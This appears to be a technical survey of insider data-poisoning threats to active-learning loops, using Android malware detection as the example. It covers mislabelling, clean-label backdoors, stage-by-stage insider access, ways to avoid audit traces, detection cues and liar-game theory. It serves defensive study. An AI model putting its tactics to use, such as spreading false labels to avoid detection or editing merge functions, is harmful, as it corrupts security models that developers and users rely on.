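# Insider data poisoning in active learning: threat model, detection and defences

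## How active learning works and what data poisoning means

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds. In each round, the model selects the unlabelled examples whose labels should improve it most, a person or another model labels them, and the developers retrain the model on the enlarged set. Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Active learning gives an attacker repeated chances to do this because it adds new data every round, and the model relies heavily on a small number of labels. An insider, someone with authorised access to some stage of the process, has opportunities that an outsider doesn't.

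Developers accept this exposure because labelling takes so much work. Marking the individual sounds in one minute of recorded speech, for example, can take nearly seven hours, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010). Active learning tries to direct that work to the examples that will improve the model most. In one of the survey's illustrations, which uses 400 artificial points drawn from two overlapping groups, a simple classifier reached 70% accuracy after training on 30 randomly chosen points and 90% after training on 30 points it selected. The gain was smaller on the real task of telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with active learning and 73% with random selection.

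### The loop

Malware detection is a case where the loop never really ends, because new software keeps arriving. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, built such a loop for Android apps, and their monthly routine has all the usual parts:

1. Developers train a first model on a labelled starting set. This set is often small, though Chen and colleagues used a full year of apps, about 30,500 from 2012, of which a tenth were malicious.
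2. New, unlabelled examples collect in a store, the pool. In 2013 that meant roughly 4,000 apps a month.
3. A rule known as the acquisition function scores every example in the pool by how useful its label would be.
4. The highest-scoring examples form the batch for that round. Chen and colleagues tried batches of 50, 100, 200 and 400 apps a month.
5. A labeller (theory papers say "oracle") supplies the answers. Here an analyst marks each app as benign or malicious and names the family of any malware.
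6. The labelled batch joins the training set, the developers retrain, and the next month begins at step 2.

A label that enters at step 5 normally stays. In the usual practice that Settles describes, the algorithm adds the new example to the labelled set and trains on it like any other. A false label from the first month can therefore still affect the model a year later, though more weakly. Chen and colleagues got better results from a "warm start", which means continuing to train last month's model, than from training a new one from scratch. Under a warm start, an old batch also affects the parameters that the next round of training starts from, so deleting a bad label from the stored data does not by itself remove its effect.

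The routine above ranks all the examples stored in a pool and takes the top of the list. A stream-based learner instead decides on each example as it arrives. It compares the example's score with a threshold, or makes a random choice weighted by the score, and then either asks for the label or discards the example for good. Settles suggests streams for devices with little memory or processing power, and finds pools much more common in applied work. With a fixed threshold, whether a streamed example gets a label depends on that example and the current model. In a pool it also depends on the other examples, so someone who can add or delete those can push an untouched example into or out of the batch.

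### Three scores for uncertainty

Most acquisition functions in practical use measure how unsure the model is. Suppose the model assigns an example x a probability for each possible class, and write p₁ for the largest of these, p₂ for the second largest, and so on. The three standard scores are:

- Least confidence: LC(x) = 1 − p₁. The learner picks the example with the highest value.
- Margin: M(x) = p₁ − p₂. The learner picks the example with the lowest value.
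- Entropy: H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over all classes. The learner picks the example with the highest value.

For example, a classifier might sort apps into benign, adware and spyware, with two apps waiting in the pool. It gives app A probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and app B probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With natural logarithms, A's entropy is 0.347 + 0.359 + 0.150 = 0.856 and B's is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.089, close to the three-class maximum of 1.099.

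| Score | App A (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | App B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | 0.856 | 1.089 | B |

If the analyst has time for only one app, the margin rule selects A and the other two rules select B. The margin rule compares only the two most probable classes, which are nearly tied for A. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes, and the model gives spyware a probability near zero for A but gives no class a probability near zero for B. Comparisons of the three rules have given mixed results, according to Settles, who suggests entropy where the aim is well-calibrated probabilities (strictly, a low logarithmic loss) and margin or least confidence where the aim is fewer wrong classifications. With only two classes, all three rules pick the example whose probability is nearest to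 one half.

Some other acquisition functions train several models and choose the examples on which they disagree, while others choose a batch that covers the pool's variety. Chen and colleagues use their own score, the pseudo loss. To compute it, they treat the model's predicted label for an app as the true one and measure how badly it fits the app's nearest neighbours in the training set. An app whose neighbours carry conflicting labels scores high and goes to an analyst. A false label in the training set can therefore affect which apps the analysts see next, in addition to its direct effect on the classifier.

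### Why a malware detector needs constant labels

Chen and colleagues trained a malware detector on one year of apps and then stopped updating it. Within six months, its F1 score had dropped from 0.99 to 0.76. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, if 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious and a detector flags 80 apps, 72 of them malicious, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is 0.80. Its accuracy is 96.4%, even though it misses 28 of the 100 malicious apps.

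Concept drift causes the decline. Malware authors add functions and disguise their code, and legitimate developers release updates, until the training data no longer resembles the apps the detector has to classify. Labelling new apps and retraining on them restores much of the performance. Over seven years of apps, a detector that was never retrained missed 38% of malware on average. The best earlier active-learning method reduced that to 14%, and the pseudo-loss method, with 200 labels a month, reduced it to 9%.

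Those apps date from 2012 to 2018, and newer collections show the same problem over a longer period. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years without any updates. One of the better ones scored an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016–2017 and 0.36 on those from 2018–2025. When they ran Chen and colleagues' loop with 400 labels a month, the scores were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.71. The gap is large, but the underlying models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

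*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower F1 for the same method, 0.43, on *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. The paper's own system reached 0.78 there. The method's scores of 0.71 on one long collection and 0.43 on another are a reason to treat any single figure with caution.

Analysts can't label every new sample by hand. Haque and colleagues put the supply of new Android malware at about 300,000 samples a month and an analyst's capacity at about 80 a day, so one analyst working 20 days could examine roughly half of one per cent. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce the number of labels needed. *HYDRA*, by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the 2023 team, matches old and new apps by the structure of their code and reports lower error rates with up to 87.5% fewer labelled samples. Using fewer labels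 cuts costs, but it also benefits anyone who controls a few of them. At the maximum reduction, each remaining label makes up eight times as large a share of the human input.

Dropping human labels entirely is also unsafe. An earlier system, DroidEvolver, retrained on its own predictions, and later researchers found that its errors quickly contaminated its training data. Chen and colleagues cite this failure in their case for using analysts.

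Their analysts were simulated, though. The experiment labelled each selected app with its eventual verdict on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on uploaded files, and treated that verdict as correct. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *DREAM* that this kind of retraining relies heavily on accurate labels, which are often unrealistic to expect. The published F1 scores were measured with what amounts to honest, competent labellers, so they do not show how the loop would perform with one dishonest analyst.

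### The three aims of poisoning

In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, by inserting examples or modifying existing ones. The corruption budget is the number or fraction of examples the attacker controls. Attackers who poison data have three main aims.

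General damage, which NIST calls an availability attack, makes the model worse overall until nobody can rely on it. In an early example, attackers sent spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail. Spam filters learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. A malware detector damaged in this way would flag so many harmless apps that its owners might switch it off. This aim is the hardest to hide because it noticeably lowers routine measures such as precision, recall and F1.

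In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model get a few particular inputs wrong, such as classifying one spyware program as benign, without changing its other predictions. A variant targets a whole subgroup, such as one malware family. These attacks may barely change the model's average scores.

A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. BadNets (2017), which NIST credits as the first such attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to images carrying the patch. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Someone has to plant the trigger in the training data, and someone has to put it into the input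 later. For a malware detector, the second person could be whoever wrote the malware, working with someone inside the antivirus firm.

### False labels and clean labels

The simplest way to poison training data is to mislabel it, for example by marking a malware file as benign. NIST notes that degrading a model's overall performance this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples. Causing a specific error takes far fewer. An attacker who controls labels can teach the model that error by inserting several mislabelled examples, so researchers have mostly studied targeted poisoning in the harder case where the attacker cannot control the labels. An insider who works as a labeller has the easier case, which has less published research.

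In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters an example but its label remains correct. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work on images. A person labels a picture by what it depicts, while the model may also learn to associate the class with a faint pattern that the person doesn't notice. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those with false labels, but honest labelling doesn't remove them.

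The malware loop suits this approach because anyone can upload files to the threat-intelligence platforms where antivirus firms collect samples. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study an attacker with this access. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs, which the defender labels benign and uses for retraining. The attacker hopes that malware with the same trigger will later pass as benign. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender labels every file correctly and that the attacker knows only a tenth of the original training data.

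The defender also runs a drift detector, which picks out the files least like the training data. These files are used for retraining, and analysts inspect the most drifted ones for malware. The attacker therefore wants the poisoned harmless files to score high on drift, so that they enter the retraining set, and the malware to score low, so that analysts don't inspect it. An insider who can submit files could attempt everything this outsider attempts, but the defender could no longer assume that labels are correct, because the attacker may be the person supplying them.

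### Who counts as an insider

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases of insider wrongdoing since 2001. In the seventh edition of its guide to insider risk, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define an insider as a person who "has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds people with knowledge of those assets, expressly includes contractors and vendors, and lists changing data among the harmful things an insider might do. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which appears in CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation*, is narrower and covers only a person with authorised access. The words "or had" in the first definition are worth keeping for a training loop, because a departed analyst's labels remain in the training set.

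All three definitions concern people, but an insider in an active-learning loop should include any person, contractor, compromised account or automated labeller with authorised access to some stage of the loop. A thief using an analyst's password can do whatever the analyst can, and a language model that supplies labels has the same role as a human labeller. The definition should also exclude unintentional harm, which Gardner and colleagues count as an insider threat, because poisoning is deliberate. A tired analyst who mislabels a file is not a poisoner, even though the resulting record may look identical to a poisoned one.

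Attack papers tend not to consider insiders. Zhi and colleagues, for example, leave the starting set out of their attack on the grounds that corrupting it typically requires insider access to the data pipeline.

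## What an insider can see and change at each stage of the loop

Few people who work on an active-learning loop have access to all of it. A labeller sees a queue of items but usually not the model, and an engineer may control the model without reading any labels. An insider's options depend mostly on which stage they can access and whether anyone else can check the records of that stage.

Ground Truth, a labelling service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a well-documented example. AWS closed it to new customers in July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, the service first sends a random sample of items to human workers. It divides their answers between a training set and a validation set, trains a model, and uses the validation set to choose a confidence threshold. If the model's confidence in an item reaches the threshold, the service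 keeps the model's label. It sends low-confidence items to the workers, adds their answers to the labelled data and retrains the model. This continues until every item has a label or the process reaches a limit, such as the budget for human labels.

Labelling software also gives people different roles. In HumanSignal's Label Studio, labellers can open only the projects that contain their own tasks. Reviewers can change labels, and managers have full control of the workspaces they belong to, according to HumanSignal's *User roles and permissions*. According to Labelbox's *Roles and permissions*, staff at outside labelling firms see only the labels their own team made.

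### Access, changes and traces

Job titles differ between organisations, but access usually splits along these lines:

| Stage | Who has access | What they can see | What they can change | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Data engineers, suppliers, anyone with upload rights | Incoming examples and their sources | Which examples enter the pool, and their content | Upload account and time; the original content only if someone kept a copy |
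| Acquisition function and settings | Machine-learning engineers | The current model and its score for each pool example | The scoring rule, batch size and exclusions | History of code and settings; scores if the team saves them |
| Assignment | Project managers | The batch, and each labeller's workload and record | Who labels which item, and how many people label it | Assignment log |
| Labelling | Employees, contractors, crowd workers, automated labellers | Items in their own queue, and the instructions | Their own labels | Account, times and original answer |
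| Adjudication | Reviewers, senior analysts | Conflicting answers and comments | Final labels on disputed items | Verdict, comments, and the earlier label if the system keeps it |
| Merging | Data engineers | All answers and all final labels | Any label, and often any example | Mismatch between original answers and final labels |
| Retraining | Machine-learning engineers, outside training firms | The whole training set and the model's parameters | Training settings, the data actually used, the model itself | Run records; a different result when someone else retrains |
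| Evaluation | Machine-learning engineers, and labellers of the test data | Scores and individual errors | Test examples, their labels, the pass mark | Old versions of the test set and past scores |

Some of these changes involve no false data. An engineer could edit the acquisition function so that it never selects samples from one malware family, and the model would then learn little about that family. Checking the labels would not reveal the edit, because every file and label would still be correct. The edit would appear only in the code history or in a count of which families had reached the analysts.

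Assignment can determine whether a dishonest labeller sees the file they want to mislabel. If a manager divides a batch at random among ten labellers, each has a 10% chance of receiving any particular file. A manager who is colluding with one of them can assign the file to that labeller.

Labellers can also influence evaluation, because Ground Truth takes its validation set from their answers. It uses 20% of the dataset for this when there are fewer than 5,000 items to label, and 10% when there are more. For image and text classification, AWS sets the confidence threshold so that it expects automatic labels to match human ones at least 95% of the time. This measures agreement with the workers, so a false answer that they give consistently would count as correct. AWS also advises customers to test the model on a representative sample of the labelled data before relying on it, but this won't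 expose dishonest labellers if the same people labelled the sample.

An insider with write access to the function that merges labellers' answers could change the label on any item with a small edit, whereas a dishonest labeller can falsify only their own answers. AWS's *Using pre-annotation and post-annotation Lambda functions* explains that in custom Ground Truth workflows the customer supplies this function, which usually combines several answers into one final label.

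That edit would leave a discrepancy. AWS's *Labeling job output data* describes a separate folder for each round containing every worker's original answer, so a colleague could recompute the final labels and compare them with the stored ones. But the original answers and the final labels are stored in the same location, which the customer chooses, so an engineer with permission to edit everything there could change both.

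Records of adjudication vary in the same way. When a reviewer adjusts the boxes workers drew around objects in an image, Ground Truth keeps the old boxes beside the new ones, and in AWS's sample record both versions are dated. Reviewers' comments go into the label's metadata, according to AWS's *Label verification and adjustment data in the output manifest*. But if a job saves a label under a name already used in the input file, the new value overwrites the old one.

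Labelling platforms also differ in who can read their logs. HumanSignal gives administrators a system-wide log of who labelled what and when, which ordinary labellers can't open. Encord lets every role open the activity log in its label queue. Open logs let colleagues notice odd activity, but they also show a malicious insider how much the system records.

### Three advantages over an outsider

Insiders may know the current model, which is hard for an outsider to learn in active learning because it changes every round. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) criticises an earlier attack whose designers assumed that the attacker knew the classifier precisely after each round of labelling. An outsider could learn this only by probing the system intensively in the short time between rounds. The number of probes needed also grows with the number of features. The earlier attack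 used an example with two features, but a document or image classifier may have tens or hundreds of thousands.

An engineer with access to the saved model does not need probes. A labeller normally has no such access, but still learns something about the model from the queue. If the acquisition function selects by uncertainty, the queue shows the labeller which examples the model's predictions were uncertain for.

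The second advantage is certainty that altered items will enter training. An outsider who uploads a poisoned file cannot be sure that the model will select it. Zhi and colleagues' simulated attacker therefore ranks the incoming images by uncertainty, labels the top ones by hand to find enough of the right class, adds the trigger, and adjusts each image to raise its uncertainty score. Someone who can edit the batch after selection can skip the adjustment.

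An insider who acts after selection knows that the model has chosen the samples they poison, which an insider at data intake can't be sure of. But in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), the attacker can alter only samples the model has already chosen, which limited clean-label attacks when few images of the target class appeared in the batch.

The third advantage is feedback after every round. An engineer who runs the evaluation can see which errors have changed since the last round and adjust the next step. A labeller gets cruder feedback, such as which kinds of items come back and whether a supervisor queries any answers. Outsiders can learn something similar by testing the product, but only after the developers release it.

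Not every insider has all three advantages. An engineer who can read the model, edit the selected batch and see the results has them all, while a contractor who only labels has certainty and a little feedback. Even the engineer doesn't know the true joint distribution of features and classes, which the attack that Miller and colleagues criticise also required. They call this requirement unrealistic "even for an inside attacker", because developers themselves can only estimate the distribution from data.

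### How far 100 labels go

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 examples and the developers buy labels for ten batches of 1,000, the default round size in Ground Truth's console. An insider controls 100 of those labels. That is 0.1% of the pool and 1% of the 10,000 labels bought, but 10% of the first batch if the insider uses all 100 there.

| After round | Labels bought so far | False share if all 100 are in round 1 | False share if there are 10 per round |
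|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

The total is the same in both cases, but the early model is much more exposed to false labels in the first. That model also chooses the second batch, so its errors can affect which examples are labelled later. The damage depends on the model and on which examples carry the false labels, not only on the percentages.

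The table leaves out the starting set. If the developers begin with 1,000 correct labels, 100 of the 2,000 labels they have after round 1 are false, or 5%. If they begin with 30,500, as Chen and colleagues did for their malware detector, the share is about 0.3%. A new project with few labels is far more exposed in its first round than an established one, unless the established project trains mainly on its newest batch.

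Using the whole budget of false labels at once is also conspicuous. If each labeller handles 100 items per batch, an insider who supplies 100 false labels in round 1 has an error rate of 100%. Spreading them over ten rounds lowers the rate to 10%, which a supervisor might attribute to difficult items. A check of only the current batch would miss the accumulated errors.

Published simulations use similar proportions. Mendez tried batches of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 examples over 5, 10 or 15 rounds, and altered 1% or 5% of each batch. Altering 1% of each 1,000-example batch for ten rounds gives 100 altered examples.

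Zhi and colleagues labelled a tenth of their pool, 1% at a time, and altered 0.5% or 1% of the whole pool. In a pool of 100,000, that is 500 or 1,000 altered examples. If the model chose at random, a tenth of these, 50 or 100 on average, would be labelled. An attacker who works before selection therefore needs to alter about ten times as many examples as one who works after it, unless they can make the model more likely to pick their examples, as Zhi and colleagues designed their attack to do.

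### The attackers in published experiments

Papers differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) lists five things an attacker might know: the features the classifier uses, its type, its learning algorithm, its training settings and its training data. White-box access means the attacker knows everything, including any defence. Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs to the model but knows nothing else about it, and grey-box access is anything in between.

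In active learning, the most useful thing for an attacker to know is how the model will score a given example. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate this directly. An attacker who sees only the confidence scores for each class can still calculate least confidence, margin or entropy exactly if they know which rule the developers use, but one who sees only the predicted label has to guess. Querying also takes a lot of traffic, and Mendez describes an earlier attack on active learning that sent the model up to 520,000 inputs.

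| What the attacker has | Where it appears | Who has it inside an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters before each selection, and write access to some incoming data | Zhi and colleagues | An engineer who can read the model and edit the intake |
| Confidence scores | Grey-box attacks | Staff who can query an internal version of the model |
| Predicted labels only | Black-box attacks | Almost anyone who uses the product |
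| Part of the selected batch, with the model's structure but not its full parameters | Mendez | A data engineer at merging; a labeller in part |
| The exact classifier every round, and the true data distribution | The attack that Miller and colleagues criticise | Nobody |

Zhi and colleagues present their attacker as an outsider but assume access more typical of an engineer. Outsiders rarely have a company's current model parameters, which someone on the machine-learning team may read every day. The results should therefore apply at least as well to a team member who can also edit incoming data. We can infer little from them about labellers, who can see neither the parameters nor the rest of the pool.

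Mendez's results also apply to some insiders more than others. In most of those experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to an image the model has selected and changes the image's label. A data engineer who edits the merged files could do both. A labeller can normally change only the label, so they could plant a backdoor only if the image already contained the trigger, perhaps because an accomplice had uploaded it. Mendez acknowledges that attackers usually can't control the selected examples in practice, but argues that outsourced labelling or data collection makes this kind of attack more realistic.

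Research on active learning gives less attention to attackers who control retraining. Miller and colleagues' 2019 survey mentions a study in which a company outsources training to a firm that turns out to be the attacker. That firm can plant a backdoor without going through labelling. In Ground Truth, a customer can use the final model from one labelling job as the starting model for a similar one, so a corrupted model could affect a later job even if that job's labels are all correct.

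### Is the insider assumption realistic?

Critics have long argued that researchers assume attackers have too much access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point to evidence that real attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and ask for threat models that take an attacker's costs into account. Gradients show how to change an input to move a model's output, and calculating them exactly requires access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that real attackers don't have the gradients of deployed models that detect network intrusions, and that outsiders aren't meant to query such systems. That paper concerns disguised inputs to a finished model, but the same objection applies to poisoning attacks that rely on the current model's parameters.

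*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible and 6.6% said it was public. About 17% allowed more than 100,000 queries or set no limit, so an attack that needs 520,000 queries would be impossible against most of their systems.

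These objections are strong for outsiders but mostly don't apply to insiders. Grosse and colleagues distinguish access within a company from access by third parties, and the figures above concern third parties. A company whose training data is closed to the public still has staff who can edit it. Miller and colleagues also distinguish insiders in their 2017 paper. They write that it is reasonable to assume an attacker has full knowledge of a classifier when the classifier is public and security isn't at stake, or when the attacker is an insider, such as an employee of the company that designed it. They relax this condition in their 2019 survey, arguing that an attacker might plausibly know the whole classifier, since secrecy is an unreliable defence, but is less likely to know about a separate detector that guards it.

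The criticism about quantity does apply to insiders. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. After the first round, the insider with 100 labels always controls less than 10% of the data, and ends with 1%. Results from those papers would apply to someone who controls merging and so could alter any share of the data, but not to one labeller among many.

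A labeller can give false answers without calculating gradients or hiding a pattern in a file, so plain mislabelling is probably the most realistic insider attack.

### Is there "no adequate defense"?

Miller and colleagues warn that an insider may have unlimited power to corrupt training data, in which case "there may be no adequate defense". This is reasonable for the case they describe, because if one person can change the data, the model, the test set and all the logs, their colleagues have nothing reliable to compare against. Most insiders have far less power, and the outcome of an attack depends on which stage of the loop they can access.

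If only one person labels each item, all of a labeller's false labels go straight into training. Ground Truth's records are little help here, because the service sets its confidence score to zero for any item labelled by a single worker.

If three people label each item and the majority decides, a lone insider succeeds only when at least one of the other two makes a mistake. Suppose there are two classes and honest labellers err independently 5% of the time. The insider's false answer then wins with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, so getting 100 false labels into training would take about 1,000 false answers. On difficult items, where honest labellers might err 20% of the time, the probability rises to 1 − 0.80² = 36%, and about 280 false answers are enough. Active learning tends to select examples that are difficult for the model, and some of those will be difficult for people too.

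An adjudicator can do more harm than that, despite seeing fewer items. Suppose two honest people label each item and the adjudicator decides when they disagree. With 5% error rates, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of items, or about 95 in a batch of 1,000. A dishonest adjudicator could choose the final label on all 95, close to the whole budget in the earlier example, and could do so every round. A second adjudicator or random checks of the decisions would reduce this power.

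At intake, an insider can alter examples but can't dictate their labels or make the model select them. Honest labelling therefore still limits the damage, though clean-label poisoning can get around it. At merging, the insider can change everything, but the changes can be undone if the original answers are stored somewhere the insider can't edit. Someone who controls retraining can swap in a different model. A colleague could check by retraining from the same data, but the comparison may not be exact because training usually involves some randomness. An insider who controls only evaluation can't corrupt the model, but can hide damage someone else has done.

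The warning therefore applies to an insider who controls merging or retraining and also the records of that stage. It is too pessimistic about an insider limited to one stage if someone else keeps an independent record.

Poisoning is much easier to detect when the developers have clean data to compare against. Miller and colleagues' 2019 survey distinguishes two situations. In the first, the developers start with clean data and an insider or some later collection corrupts it, so they can test whether adding the new data makes the model less accurate on a clean validation set. In the second, which is harder, the poison may have been there from the start, and no dates or records of origin identify a clean part. An active-learning loop should be closer to the first situation because its labels arrive in dated batches. But the test works only if the starting set and validation set are clean,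 and it is meant for attacks that lower overall accuracy, so a backdoor could pass it.

### Careless, bribed, hacked or faulty

Suppose an audit finds that one account labelled 100 malicious apps "benign". The labeller may have been careless or taken a bribe, a thief may have used their password, or the account may belong to a faulty automated labeller. The false labels and their effect on the model can be identical in all four cases, although only the bribed labeller and the thief clearly acted deliberately.

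The surrounding records may help tell them apart. For each answer, AWS stores the worker's ID, the times they accepted and submitted the task, and the number of seconds they actively worked on it. In its sample record, the worker submitted an answer 43 seconds after accepting the task and spent 40.5 of those seconds working. If a company uses its own workforce, the record also identifies the login account. Each final label has a field that shows whether a person or automatic labelling produced it.

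A careless labeller might answer very quickly and make mistakes across many kinds of app. Someone who has taken a bribe might work at a normal speed and make mistakes mainly on one malware family. A stolen account might show a sudden change in working hours or speed. An automated labeller might repeat the same error on every similar file, at any hour. These patterns are plausible but untested, and each could have another explanation. An honest analyst may also make mistakes mainly on one family because it is especially difficult. A worker who copies answers from a language model will produce machine errors that are recorded as human.

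The distinction matters most when developers decide which other labels to distrust. After a password theft, they need to recheck everything the account has submitted since the theft. If an automated labeller has a fault, they need to recheck everything the faulty version labelled, possibly under several accounts. If a labeller was bribed, the starting date may be unknown, so all of that person's work is suspect, including labels that have already helped to choose later batches.

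## What theory says about how many false labels can be tolerated

A false label can change which examples people label next. Theorists have worked out how much harm this can do and how many extra labels it takes to prevent it. They study learners far simpler than a malware detector, but their results show why early labels can matter so much, and some of the limits apply to every learner.

### One false label in a binary search

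Suppose 10,000 files are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, in order of risk score. Files above 0.3 are malicious and files below it are benign. The learner is told that a cut-off exists and must find it by requesting labels. Binary search starts with the file at 0.5. That file is malicious, so the cut-off must be lower, and the next request is for the file at 0.25. Repeating this finds the cut-off with about 14 honest labels, because 14 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities.

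Now suppose the labeller falsely labels the first file benign. The learner searches the upper half instead. The other 13 labels correctly mark files above 0.5 as malicious, so the search closes in on 0.5 from above and never queries a lower file. The final cut-off is near 0.5, and the learner misclassifies everything between 0.3 and 0.5, which is 20% of the files.

A binary search with one false label always ends next to the file that carried it. The final error is therefore the distance from that file to the true cut-off:

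| Query | Score of the file | Error if only this label is false | Worst case for any cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 1.9% | 3.1% |

The most harm a false label can do halves with each query, so a false label at the first query can do 512 times as much harm as one at the tenth.

A learner could instead collect all 10,000 labels in random order and pick the cut-off that contradicts the fewest of them. One flipped label can move this cut-off by at most two places, an error of 0.02%. A hundred flipped labels can move it by at most 200 places, or 2%, regardless of when they arrive. But this learner needs about 700 times as many labels as the binary search.

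### Searching with a liar

The obvious protection is to repeat each question. If the labeller may lie at most k times in total, asking each question 2k + 1 times and taking the majority answer always gives the truth. For one lie, this raises the number of labels in the example from 14 to 42. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) reduces the repetition in a closely related search by asking a question only until one answer has come up k + 1 times. In the example, this method takes at most 29 labels.

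The learner can do better still by checking several earlier answers at once. Mathematicians study this as the Rényi–Ulam game, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam seem to have proposed independently. One player picks one of N objects, and the other has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, but some of the answers may be lies.

A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions, q, when the answerer may lie once. For each object there are q + 1 possible sequences of answers, one with no lie and q with a lie in a particular place. No two objects can share a sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. Since there are only 2^q sequences altogether, N(q + 1) can be at most 2^q. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that for even N the smallest q satisfying this condition is always enough, a result that Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with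 one lie*, state along with a short proof for many values of N. For N = 10,000:

- With 17 questions, 10,000 × 18 = 180,000, which is more than 2¹⁷ = 131,072.
- With 18 questions, 10,000 × 19 = 190,000, which is less than 2¹⁸ = 262,144.

Protecting against one lie therefore takes four extra questions. Osthus and Watkinson's own strategy needs 19 questions here, but it shows why so few extra questions are enough. The questioner first asks for the 14 binary digits of the object's number. One object then fits all the answers, and 14 others fit all but one. The last five questions only have to separate these 15 candidates, so the questioner doesn't need to recheck each digit.

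A learner that asks for labels has less freedom than a player in the general game, who can ask about any set of objects. Each label shows only whether the cut-off lies above or below one file. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys results for both kinds of question. By those results, the minimum in the example is 18 or 19 for above-or-below questions with one lie. If the learner could ask about any point on the line and only had to narrow the cut-off's possible positions to a total length of 0.0001, the minimum would be exactly 18.

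| Possible lies | Always repeat 2k + 1 times | Repeat until k + 1 answers match | Fewest possible, with any yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 42 | 29 | 18 |
| 2 | 70 | 44 | 22 or 23 |
| 3 | 98 | 59 | 25 or 26 |

When the number of lies is large, the learner must ask about three more questions for each additional lie. In theory, protection therefore requires few extra questions, provided that the learner plans for lies and k is small.

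The game models a dishonest labeller fairly well, because the labeller also sees each question before deciding whether to lie. But it assumes that each repeated false answer uses up another lie. In a real loop, asking the same labeller again may produce the same false label, so repetition is useful only if different people answer. Pelc also covers a version in which a repeated question would always get the same wrong answer, so the questioner never repeats one. With one lie and more than three objects, the search takes no longer than when repeats are allowed, because other questions can check the earlier answers. For the cut-off, labels on neighbouring files can provide much of this checking.

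### Why the rules change the tolerable share of lies

A fixed number of lies suits an insider with a small budget. An insider who labels a steady share of every batch tells more lies as the project grows, so the useful measure is the share r of answers that may be false. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that the largest tolerable share depends on the rules:

| Rule | The questioner can win if r is below |
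|---|---|
| The liar sees all the questions before answering any | 1/4 |
| The liar answers one question at a time, and only the total counts | 1/3 |
| The liar must stay within the share r at every point in the game | 1/2 |

Below each threshold, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Once N is large enough, no number of questions is enough if the fraction of lies reaches 1/3 or 1/2 under their respective rules, or exceeds 1/4 when the liar sees all the questions before answering.

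The limit of 1/4 comes from pairs of objects that are hard to tell apart. When there are many objects, a yes-or-no question separates at most about half of all the pairs. So for any fixed list of questions, some pair has different true answers on at most about half of them. A liar who can read the whole list can find that pair and answer half of the separating questions in favour of one object and half in favour of the other. The liar then lies on about a quarter of the list, and the questioner cannot tell which object is right.

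If the questioner can wait for each answer before choosing the next question, later questions can concentrate on the objects that remain plausible, and the limit rises to 1/3. Each possible lie requires three more questions, so with q questions and up to rq lies, the questioner needs about 3rq questions plus a fixed number. The q questions are enough only if r is less than 1/3. Elwyn Berlekamp had proved the same limit for an equivalent problem, sending a message over a noisy channel with feedback, according to *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (2022).

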